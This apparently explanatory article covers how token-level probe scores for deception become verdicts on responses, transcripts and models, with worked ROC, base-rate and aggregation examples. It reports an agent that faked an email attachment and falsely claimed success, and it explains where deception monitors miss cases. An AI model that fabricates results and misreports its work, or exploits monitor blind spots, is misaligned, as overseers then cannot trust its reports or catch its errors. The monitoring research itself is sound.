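# Aggregating token-level probe scores into verdicts on transcripts and models

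## Probe scores, ROC curves and units

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes large arrays of internal numbers as it does so. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on these numbers to recognise some property of the text or of the model's state, such as deception or an attempt at misuse. The probe gives every token a score.

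People who use probes usually have to decide about something larger than a token, such as whether to withhold an answer, stop an agent mid-task or refuse to release a model. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the purpose of monitoring as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Turning token scores into such decisions takes several more steps, and a probe that separates tokens well can still lead to poor decisions if those steps go wrong.

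### From activation to token score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. Activations encode the model's internal state, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't understand them by reading the raw numbers.

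A linear probe reduces the list to a single number. It multiplies each value in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The x's are the activation's values, the w's are the probe's weights, d is the number of values and b is the constant. Suppose an activation had only three values, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe had weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5. The token score would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0. A higher score means a more suspicious token.

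Training finds weights and a constant that give high scores to examples labelled bad and low scores to examples labelled harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take activations from a layer in the middle of the model and minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They also pass the score through the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the scores. It would turn the 1.0 above into 0.73, which can safely be read as a 73% chance of deception only if someone has checked the probe's figures against data like those it will be used on.

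Probes are attractive mainly because they take little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, has put such probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those probes score the user's prompt, while probes for deception mostly score the model's own output.

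### Token, response, transcript, model

A unit is the thing that somebody labels, scores and counts once. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of everyday errands that agents carry out under pressure. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often over many turns. One example from the benchmark contains all four units that matter for probes. A user asked the agent to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and to forward the return-label email to a friend. The forwarding failed because the attachment was unreadable. The agent then wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable return label.

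A token here might be the word "printable" in that report. The response is the whole report, which the model produced as one continuous output. The transcript is the record of the full run, from the user's request through the failed forward to the final message. Runs in this benchmark averaged 16 turns. The model is the system that produced the run, and an auditor may have to pass or fail the model as a whole.

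A label at one level does not determine the label at the next. Most of the words in the false report would look the same in an honest one, but one misleading message makes the whole run deceptive, however many honest turns came before it. One deceptive run is weak grounds for calling a model untrustworthy. Among the runs it could decide, an automated judge in the same study found deception in 114 of 459 by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 of 466 by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. These proportions estimate each model's misbehaviour rate, the share of its transcripts in which the behaviour really occurs. Token labels cannot determine what rate makes a model untrustworthy, so someone still has to choose that threshold.

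The four units also differ greatly in number. Nine models that each attempt 477 tasks produce 4,293 runs, roughly 69,000 turns at 16 turns a run, and far more tokens. Researchers can measure a 1% error rate on the turns but not on the nine models, where a single mistake gives an error rate of 11%.

The unit to be judged depends on the task. In a May 2026 account of AI oversight, AISI distinguishes auditing models for concerning propensities before deployment from monitoring their behaviour during use. An audit produces a verdict on the model, while monitoring usually produces one on a response or a transcript, in time for someone to act on it.

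### A worked ROC curve

The table lists ten invented responses, four deceptive and six harmless, ranked by probe score. In each row, the two right-hand columns show the result of flagging that response and every response above it.

| Response | In truth | Score | Deceptive responses flagged (TPR) | Harmless responses flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 4.1 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
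| B | harmless | 3.6 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| C | deceptive | 3.2 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| D | deceptive | 2.9 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| E | harmless | 2.3 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| F | deceptive | 1.8 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| G | harmless | 1.1 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| H | harmless | 0.4 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| I | harmless | −0.6 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
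| J | harmless | −1.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad units the user flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless units the user flags. Both depend on the operating threshold, the single cutoff the user applies in practice. With a threshold of 2.5, the user flags A, B, C and D, for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 17%. With a threshold of 1.5, the user flags all four deceptive responses, but the FPR doubles to 33%.

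The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in many papers) summarizes the curve in one number. A probe that guesses at random has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen bad unit outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the table, four deceptive and six harmless responses form 24 pairs. Response A outscores all six harmless ones, C and D outscore five each, and F outscores four. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

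### The whole curve and one point on it

AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Adding 2 to every score in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.83. However, a user who keeps the threshold at 2.5 now flags everything from A to G, and the FPR rises from 17% to 50%. This kind of shift is a practical concern when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore tracks the operating point (the TPR and FPR at the frozen threshold) separately from the AUC. One of its measures is the realised FPR divided by the intended FPR, so 1 is on target. In the toy example, with a target of 17%, it would be 3.

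Probes with the same AUC can also have quite different curves. Suppose a second probe ranks one harmless response first, then all four deceptive ones, then the other five harmless ones. A third probe ranks three deceptive responses first, then four harmless ones, then the last deceptive one, then the last two harmless ones. Like the original probe, each ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly. If the user accepts no false alarms, the original probe catches one of the four deceptive responses, the second catches none, and the third catches three.

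Real probes show the same gap between AUC and TPR at a low FPR. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect explicit false claims by agents and tested it on 37 runs that contained such claims and 295 that did not. They replayed the runs through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. The AUC was 0.979, which is close to perfect, but at an FPR of 1% the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Each of these runs changes the TPR by almost three percentage points, so the figures are rough, but the difference between 7 and 37 is too large for the small sample to explain. The TPR is measured over whole runs and the FPR over single neutral turns, so these figures can't be used to calculate how many harmless runs the probe would wrongly flag.

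A higher AUC does not guarantee more detections at the threshold in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combined activations with information visible outside the model. Their thresholds were fixed in advance to meet a false-alarm budget, the highest FPR that the user will accept for a named unit. At a 5% budget, a monitor for high-stakes prompts with an AUC of 0.957 caught 64% of its targets, while one that predicted refusals had a lower AUC, 0.935, and caught 72%. The two were tested on different data, so their detection rates are not directly comparable, but ranking them by AUC alone would have given the opposite order. A third monitor, which watched agents, had an AUC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 bad cases at its 5% budget, though the test was two cases short of its planned minimum.

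### How many flags are correct

TPR is computed only over the bad units and FPR only over the harmless ones, so neither changes if bad units become rarer. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, can fall a lot.

Take 10,000 transcripts of which 10 are bad, and a probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 bad transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Of some 109 flags, 9 are correct, or 8%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the same probe at the same threshold would raise 900 correct flags and 90 false ones, and 91% would be correct. In general, where r is the share of units that are bad,

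share of correct flags = r × TPR ÷ (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

*AgentDecept* measured deception rates under deliberate pressure, and the rates differ enough between models to greatly change the share of a probe's flags that would be correct. If a probe had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5% on every model's runs, about 83% of its flags on Gemini 3.1 Pro would be correct, against about 25% on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every flag on Claude Opus 5 would be false, because the judge found no deception in that model's runs.

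AUC also does not depend on base rates. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls, counts this as an advantage, and it is one for the study's purpose because it allows a fair comparison between models that make errors at different rates. But someone staffing a review team cannot estimate from the AUC how much of the team's time will go on false alarms.

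*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector of false successes, which are runs where an agent claims to have finished a task that it has not. The detector works on the text of the run and is not a probe, but the arithmetic is the same. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs catches 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags are false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes and that the FPR was about 5%. The paper therefore treats the detector as a way to choose runs for human review and advises against letting it act alone.

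Serious misbehaviour in ordinary use may be much rarer than that. OpenAI used a language model to monitor tens of millions of its own staff's coding sessions with AI. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. That is at most about one in 10,000. A probe with an FPR of 1% would raise 100,000 false alarms over ten million harmless sessions.

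### Three choices behind a verdict

Gao observes that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold rather than an AUC. Anyone turning a trained probe's scores into a verdict has to choose all three.

The unit being classified determines the consequences of a false alarm and the denominator of every reported percentage. A false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per response is therefore not equivalent to an FPR of 1% per transcript.

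The ROC curve also depends on the aggregation rule, the function that turns many lower-level scores into one score for the larger unit. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe takes the mean over tokens, as do the deception probes of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, while Zhang and colleagues take the maximum. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one response has nine tokens scoring 0 and one scoring 5, and another has ten tokens that all score 1. The second response ranks higher by the mean (1 against 0.5), but the first ranks higher by the maximum (5 against 1). If enough pairs of responses change order in this way, the two rules produce different ROC curves from the same token scores.

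The threshold is chosen last because its scale depends on the aggregation rule. A cutoff of 2 would flag the first of those two responses under the maximum but neither under the mean.

Published results often give only an AUC for one unit. Gao says that researchers commonly summarise a probe's quality by AUC, accuracy or its gain over a simple text classifier. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that a single all-purpose deception probe improves AUC by 0.032, and that matching probes to types of deception with hindsight improves it by 0.108. A user can't work out from either number how many more lies the probes would catch at an FPR of 1%.

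## Where token labels come from and what a token-level AUC compares

A token-level AUC requires a label for every token it counts. People can often agree that a whole response is deceptive, but it is harder to say which of its tokens are. Researchers assign token labels in several ways, and their choice of method can change the AUC of the same probe from almost perfect to almost random.

### How a token gets its label

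The easiest method is to give each token the label of its response. Every token in a deceptive response counts as bad, including "the" and "and", and every token in an honest response counts as harmless. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, notes that this kind of labeling marks many harmless items as bad but no bad items as harmless.

A more expensive method is to have an annotator, usually another language model, mark the relevant words. Zhang and colleagues derived the labels for real agent runs from their judge's verdicts. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so they also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to write matching deceptive and honest dialogues and to identify the relevant turns and stretches of text. For factual errors, an annotator can check words against evidence. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*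 (2025) uses a dataset built this way. A system picks out names, places, dates and citations, searches for evidence, and labels each item "supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information".

Counting the tokens with insufficient information as either true or false would put errors into the labels, but leaving them out makes the test easier than real use, where the probe has to score them too.

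Researchers also leave tokens out because of their position. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows scores only inside a mask, a chosen set of token positions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses every token of the response to test a deception probe on role-playing, but only the last token to test truthfulness probes on a set of factual questions. An AUC over last tokens is an AUC over responses, because each response contributes one token.

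### When one bad token makes a bad response

Multiple-instance learning is machine learning on groups of items, called bags, where only the bag has a label. For probes, the bag is a response and the items are its tokens. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) credit this assumption to a 1997 paper by Dietterich and colleagues in *Provable Multi-instance Deep AUC Maximization with Stochastic Pooling*. The original application was drug discovery, where a molecule can fold into many shapes and counts as active if at least one of them binds to the target.

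Work on hallucination (false statements a model makes up) has adopted this framework. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) treats each response as a bag of token states with one label, and *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) assumes that only a few tokens carry the information. Assuming this is reasonable for an answer with one wrong name, but deception often violates the standard assumption.

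An agent that conceals a failed step may write only true sentences, so its response is deceptive even though no single token is. In other cases the deception depends on a combination of passages. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, give the example of beach photographs, which a classifier can recognise only if it finds both sand and water. The agent's claim to have sent a printable return label was likewise false only because the attachment had been unreadable several turns earlier. Deception can also accumulate, since twenty vague phrases in a row may amount to evasion even though one is normal. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, use the term "collective assumption" for all cases where more than one item determines the label.

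The assumption can also fail for honest responses. An honest answer may quote someone else's lie, and a probe may reasonably give those words a high score. Similarly, Cheplygina and colleagues point out that most social websites have a page about security settings, but that filing these sites under "security" would be wrong.

Sometimes the words themselves don't show whether a text is deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares pairs of texts that differ only in whether the system's instructions set a deceptive or an honest persona. Any difference in the scores of the shared tokens must therefore come from the context, and an annotator asked to mark the deceptive words would have no good reason to choose one over another.

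### What inherited labels do to the AUC

Suppose only a share h of the tokens in deceptive responses carries any signal, and the probe's scores for the rest have the same distribution as its scores for tokens in honest responses. Carbonneau and colleagues call h the witness rate. Let the true AUC be the chance that a token with signal scores higher than a token without it.

With inherited labels, the measured AUC is the chance that a random token from a deceptive response outscores a random token from an honest one. The token from the deceptive response carries signal with probability h, and then it wins with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability 1 − h it is an ordinary token, and then it wins half the time. Adding the two gives

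measured AUC = h × true AUC + (1 − h)/2

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, prove the same relation in terms of the ranking error, which is 1 minus the AUC.

For a true AUC of 0.998, the measured AUC is 0.749 if half of the tokens carry signal, 0.550 if a tenth do, and about 0.505 if a hundredth do. If a fraction h of the tokens carry signal, even a perfect probe cannot score above (1 + h)/2, so a low AUC on inherited labels is weak evidence against a probe.

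In principle, a researcher who knows h can recover the true AUC by subtracting 0.5 from the measured AUC, dividing by h and adding 0.5 back. But dividing by h magnifies any error in the measured AUC. If h is 0.01, a sampling error of 0.002 becomes an error of 0.2 in the recovered AUC.

Inherited labels do less damage when researchers use them to train or compare probes. Under the formula, measured AUC rises linearly with true AUC, so the probe with the highest true AUC also has the highest measured AUC. Xie and colleagues draw this conclusion for training, although their bound on the error from a limited sample grows in proportion to 1/h.

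*Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) shows that training on inherited labels can produce a classifier that ranks items well but has a poor cutoff. In one test on artificial data, harmless items kept their correct label only 10% of the time. Given enough examples, a standard linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.95, but its accuracy stayed below 50.2%.

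Their result requires every kind of harmless item to appear in some negative bags. They illustrate this with a search for photographs of spoons. If every photograph with a spoon also contains a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, a classifier cannot learn which of the two is the target. A deception probe has the same problem if all the deceptive responses in its training data are role-plays and none of the honest ones are. Its measured AUC on similar data could then be much higher than the formula predicts, because the "ordinary" tokens in the deceptive responses would also score high.

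### Two kinds of deceptive response

An invented example, also used later to compare aggregation rules, shows how much the location of the signal matters. Every response has 500 tokens, and the token scores are independent. In a harmless response, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

In the concentrated case, 5 of the 500 tokens in a deceptive response have their scores raised by 4, and the other 495 have scores like those in a harmless response. This resembles an ordinary answer with one false statement in it. In the diffuse case, all 500 scores are raised by 0.2, which resembles a persona that slightly affects every word.

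The difference between two independent scores with variance 1 has variance 2. If one score is raised by d, it is higher than the other with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.998 for d = 4 and 0.556 for d = 0.2.

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raised tokens in a deceptive response | 5 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Size of the rise | 4 | 0.2 |
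| Share h | 0.01 | 1 |
| AUC of raised tokens against harmless ones | 0.998 | 0.556 |
| AUC with inherited labels | 0.505 | 0.556 |

The probe looks far better in the concentrated case if an annotator marks the raised tokens, but slightly better in the diffuse case if the labels are inherited. How well the probe separates whole responses also depends on the aggregation rule, so it can't be worked out from either figure alone.

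Real token scores are not independent, though assuming they are keeps the arithmetic simple. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* reports that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. As a result, 500 real tokens usually contain less evidence than 500 independent ones.

### Pooled AUC and AUC within a response

Token-level AUCs also differ in which tokens they compare. A pooled AUC compares every bad token with every harmless token across all responses. A within-response AUC compares the bad tokens in each response only with the harmless tokens in that response, then averages the results over responses.

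Suppose an agent writes two responses of ten tokens each. One falsely says that it "successfully sent" a refund, and the other truthfully says that it "successfully sent" a dinner invitation. An annotator marks those two words as bad in the refund response and leaves the other 18 tokens across both responses labeled harmless.

A topic probe gives a score of 1 to every token in a message about money and 0 to every other token. A wording probe gives 1 to "successfully" and "sent" wherever they occur and 0 to every other token.

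| Probe | Pooled AUC, marked words | AUC within the refund message | Pooled AUC, inherited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wording | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The topic probe has learned nothing about deception. It cannot find the false words in the refund message, and it would give the same high scores to an honest message about a refund. Its pooled AUC is still 0.78 because the bad tokens outscore all ten tokens in the dinner message. Adding more honest messages on other subjects would raise the AUC towards 1.

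The wording probe finds the false words perfectly and has the higher pooled AUC on marked words, but it scores the same words just as high in the honest message. The two messages have identical sets of scores, so neither the mean nor the maximum can distinguish them. A probe can therefore have an excellent token-level AUC and still be useless for classifying responses.

A pooled AUC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

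pooled AUC = w × AUC within responses + (1 − w) × AUC between responses

Here w is the share of pairs in which both tokens come from the same response, and the AUC within responses counts every such pair equally. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of machine learning in medicine, gives an equivalent formula for groups of patients. In the example with two messages, 16 of the 36 pairs come from the same response. With 50 messages of each kind, only 800 of 90,000 pairs (0.9%) do. So in a dataset of realistic size, the pooled AUC is almost no evidence of whether a probe can find the false words within a response.

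The within-response AUC leaves out honest responses, because they have no bad tokens to compare, so it misses any false alarms the probe would raise on them. It also ignores differences in the general level of scores between responses, which matter a great deal to a user with a single threshold. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) compares the same two kinds of AUC for software that judges physical exercises, grouping scores by person rather than by response, and concludes that neither is always the right one for deployment. A reviewer who wants to know where to look in a flagged response needs the within-response AUC, while someone deciding which responses to flag needs comparisons between responses, preferably on the same topic.

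### Long responses and easy sources

Pooling also gives long responses more weight. Suppose a test set has ten deceptive responses, nine with 100 tokens and one with 5,000. With inherited labels, the long response supplies 85% of the bad tokens. If tokens from the short responses outscore harmless tokens 95% of the time and tokens from the long one do so only 50% of the time, the pooled AUC is 0.57. Weighting each response equally would give 0.905. Likewise, one long honest document can supply most of the harmless tokens.

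Averaging over groups removes this effect only if every group has equal weight. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), which analyses tissue images, computes an AUC within each group of diagnoses and weights it by the group's number of cases. If researchers weighted each response's AUC by its number of tokens in the same way, the longest responses would still dominate the average.

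The same problem arises one level up, when researchers pool whole responses from different datasets. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking, which is when a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Their detectors read text and are not probes. The main test covered 5,021 examples from six datasets, where each example is a model's whole output on a task. They warn that a pooled AUC can reward a detector for separating easy positives in one dataset from easy negatives in another, so they also report the average of the AUCs computed within each dataset.

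| Detector | Pooled AUC | Average AUC per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash has the highest pooled figure and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest average, although the differences between them are small. GPT-5 Nano's average is higher than its pooled figure, so pooling does not always raise a detector's score. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes how this can happen when a classifier ranks cases well within every group but its scores are not comparable between groups.

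Neither figure shows which datasets a detector does worse on. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.878 on the two datasets of long runs with software tools, and 0.978 on the other four. Those two datasets also differ from the rest in subject matter, labelling and length, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to tool use alone.

### Good on items, poor on bags

Researchers in multiple-instance learning have studied for years whether a classifier that is good on items is also good on bags. Carbonneau and colleagues give an extreme example in which a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative bag. It is right about 99% of the negative items but wrong about every negative bag, because under the standard assumption one flagged item is enough to flag the bag.

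Vanwinckelen shows that which of two classifiers is better can depend on how items are grouped. Classifier A flags 90% of bad items and 80% of harmless ones. Classifier B flags 20% of bad items and 30% of harmless ones. If one item in seven is bad, A classifies 30% of the items correctly and B about 63%.

The items can be grouped into equal numbers of good and bad bags. If each good bag has five harmless items and each bad bag has one bad item and one harmless one, A gets roughly half of the bags right and B only 30%. If each good bag has one harmless item and each bad bag has one bad item and five harmless ones, A gets 60% right and B 78%. The classifiers and the overall mix of items are the same in both arrangements.

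The same problem occurs with AUC. Vanwinckelen ran 14 learning algorithms on sets of photographs, treating each photograph as a bag and its segments, about 31 per photograph, as the items. On the three sets shown in detail, the rank correlation between item AUC and bag AUC was −0.41, −0.56 and −0.43, so algorithms that did better on segments tended to do worse on photographs. On one set, the algorithm with the best item AUC (0.833) had a bag AUC of 0.314, while the one with the best bag AUC (0.966) had an item AUC of 0.568.

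Other datasets gave positive correlations, between 0.46 and 0.82 on three sets of newsgroup posts and between 0.45 and 0.96 on three sets made from ordinary tables of data. For algorithms that only classify bags, Vanwinckelen scored each item as a bag of one, which may also explain part of the disagreement. Probe researchers do something similar when they train a probe on the average activation of a response and then use its scores to colour individual tokens.

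### Training on marked tokens

If inherited labels are noisy, marking the relevant tokens might produce a better probe. A forum post, *Try training token-level probes*, describes a small test of this idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated roughly 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false tokens in some of the incorrect answers.

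Haiku's marking was unreliable. It skipped tokens in about 10% of the roughly 150 samples and found nothing false in about 30%. The author discarded these samples, which left around 100. This probably made the task easier, because errors that Haiku missed are likely to be harder for a probe to detect as well.

The author trained four linear probes on activations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. One used the mean activation of each answer, one used the last token, one used all tokens with inherited labels, and one used the tokens that Haiku had marked. The probe with inherited labels did badly, which the author expected because the early words of an answer don't indicate whether it will be false. If the author also tested it on inherited labels, those labels would have lowered its result, by the formula above, however good the probe was.

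The probe trained on marked tokens mostly gave high scores to the incorrect words and low scores to everything else, although it missed some city names. The mean probe was much less precise. Its highest-scoring token was the same in the correct and incorrect versions of an answer, the same flaw as the wording probe has in the example of the two messages.

More surprisingly, when the author used the token scores to classify complete answers, the probe trained on marked tokens beat the mean probe, even though it had been trained on 114 statements and the mean probe on more than 600. The two probes had different training and test sets, and the author warns that luck may have played a part. The author also used the test data to choose a training setting.

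The probe did not transfer well to factual statements in another format. Because Claude had written the answers, the experiment could not test whether a probe detects a model's own intention to lie. A probe also cannot detect some errors at the token where an annotator would mark them. If a sentence begins "The human heart has two" and the next word is "chambers", the number is wrong, but the model has not yet processed "chambers" when the probe reads the activation at "two".

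## Averaging token scores, and which tokens to average

The simplest way to score a whole response is to average the scores of its tokens. This works very well when deception slightly raises every token's score, but badly when a long, mostly honest answer contains one false sentence. The best choice of which tokens to average differs from one behaviour to another.

### What averaging does to signal and noise

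If a response has n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, its score is

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues works this way. Because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, averaging the activations first and scoring the result once gives the same answer. That no longer holds if each token score passes through the logistic function before averaging. Suppose one response has nine tokens at −2 and one at 20, and another has ten tokens at −1. The raw averages are 0.2 and −1, so the first response ranks higher. With the logistic function, the averages are 0.21 and 0.27, so the second ranks higher, because no single token can contribute more than 1 to the sum.

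Averaging reduces noise. If n token scores are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n, which halves when the number of tokens quadruples.

Averaging can also reduce the signal. If deception raises k of the n scores by an amount δ, it adds kδ to the sum and kδ/n to the mean. The signal keeps its full size only if every token carries it. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

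separation = (kδ/n) ÷ (σ/√n) = kδ ÷ (σ√n)

The separation is the difference between the mean scores of deceptive and harmless responses, in standard deviations of the response score. If the response scores are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(separation/√2). The TPR at an FPR of 1% is Φ(separation − 2.33), because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

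When every token carries the signal, k equals n and the separation grows with the square root of the length. When k is fixed, the separation shrinks as the response gets longer, so a single false sentence eventually becomes undetectable from the average.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures this dilution with k = 1, using pairs of texts that are identical except for a final "Yes" or "No". A language model computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so the two texts have identical activations until the last token. The difference between their average activations should therefore be the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. The measured ratio of the last-token difference to the average difference matched the number of tokens with a mean error of 0.002.

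### The concentrated and diffuse cases

The example from the discussion of token labels has 500 independent token scores per response, each with variance 1. The standard deviation of their mean is therefore 1/√500, or about 0.045. In the concentrated case, deception raises five scores by 4, which raises the mean by 20/500 = 0.04. In the diffuse case, it raises all 500 scores, and therefore the mean, by 0.2.

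| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of raised tokens against harmless ones | 0.998 | 0.556 |
| Rise in the mean score | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 0.89 | 4.47 |
| AUC of responses | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 8% | 98% |

The probe that almost perfectly separates false words from harmless ones classifies responses poorly, while the one that is barely better than chance on tokens classifies them very well. In both cases, the mean-score threshold for a 1% FPR is 0.104. Deceptive responses in the concentrated case average only 0.04, so the user misses 92% of them.

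The mean depends only on the total of the scores. Deception adds 5 × 4 = 20 to the total in the concentrated case and 500 × 0.2 = 100 in the diffuse case. If the false statement covered 25 tokens instead of five, deception would add 100 in both cases, and the two response-level ROC curves would be the same.

### The effective number of tokens

These figures assume independent token scores, which real responses do not have. If ρⱼ is the correlation between scores that are j tokens apart, the variance of the mean is

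(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − j/n)ρⱼ for j from 1 to n − 1]

Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many independent tokens would produce an equally noisy mean. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours and falls by a fifth with each additional token of distance. The expression then equals about 8.9, so the mean of 500 tokens is as noisy as the mean of about 56 independent ones.

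This hurts the diffuse case most. Its response AUC falls from 0.999 to 0.86, and its TPR at 1% FPR falls from 98% to 20%. In the concentrated case, the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.58 and the TPR from 8% to 2%. The token-level AUCs in the table do not change, because they depend on the distribution of single scores, not on how neighbouring scores are related. A researcher who knows only the token-level AUC therefore cannot tell whether the response-level TPR in the diffuse case is 98% or 20%.

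If every pair of token scores in a response has correlation r, no matter how far apart the tokens are, the effective number of independent tokens is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.02, a response of 500 tokens is equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and a response of 5,000 tokens to just under 50. Scores could be correlated this way if the topic of a response pushes them all up or down together.

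Activations show both kinds of correlation. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) compared the activations of tokens at different distances from each other in ordinary English text, using five open models. The similarity faded more slowly in deeper layers, and over long distances it levelled off above zero. They trace the remaining similarity to the average activation of each text, and find that this component also grows with depth. A probe in a deeper layer may therefore have fewer effective tokens to average, even if its token scores are more accurate.

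However, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured whole activations, and a probe reads only one direction in them, where correlations may be stronger or weaker. To estimate the effective number for a particular probe, a researcher can take harmless responses of similar length and divide the variance of the token scores by the variance of the response means. If the token scores have variance 1 and the response means have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effective number is 1/0.15², or about 44.

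Persistent correlation between token scores is harmful only when it comes from something other than the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. A deceptive persona that affects a whole response also makes the response's token scores rise together, and the shared component is then the signal.

### Which tokens to average

A researcher can average scores over the whole response, only the claim that matters, or the last few tokens, or use the last token's score alone. The table shows how much this choice matters in the running example. It again assumes independent scores, and it compares the shorter spans with equally long spans in harmless responses.

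| Tokens averaged | Concentrated: AUC and TPR at 1% FPR | Diffuse: AUC and TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.74, 8% | 0.999, 98% |
| 50, including the five raised ones in the concentrated case | 0.98, 69% | 0.84, 18% |
| Five, all of them raised | 1.00, 100% | 0.62, 3% |

Averaging over a short span works very well if the span contains the false statement, but it discards useful tokens if the signal is spread throughout the response. Someone also has to find the right span without looking at the probe's scores, in harmless responses too. If a user instead picked the highest-scoring span of every response, the scores of harmless responses would also rise, and the figures in the table would no longer hold.

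The last token avoids this difficulty because its position is always known. Its activation can also contain information about everything before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this information is compressed and filtered, so averaging over a text can recover signals that no single token's activation retains.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares the two choices on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a separate probe for each. One set of probes detects high-stakes situations, where the model's actions could have serious consequences, and another detects sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The figures below are for probes whose weights are the difference between the two classes' average activations.

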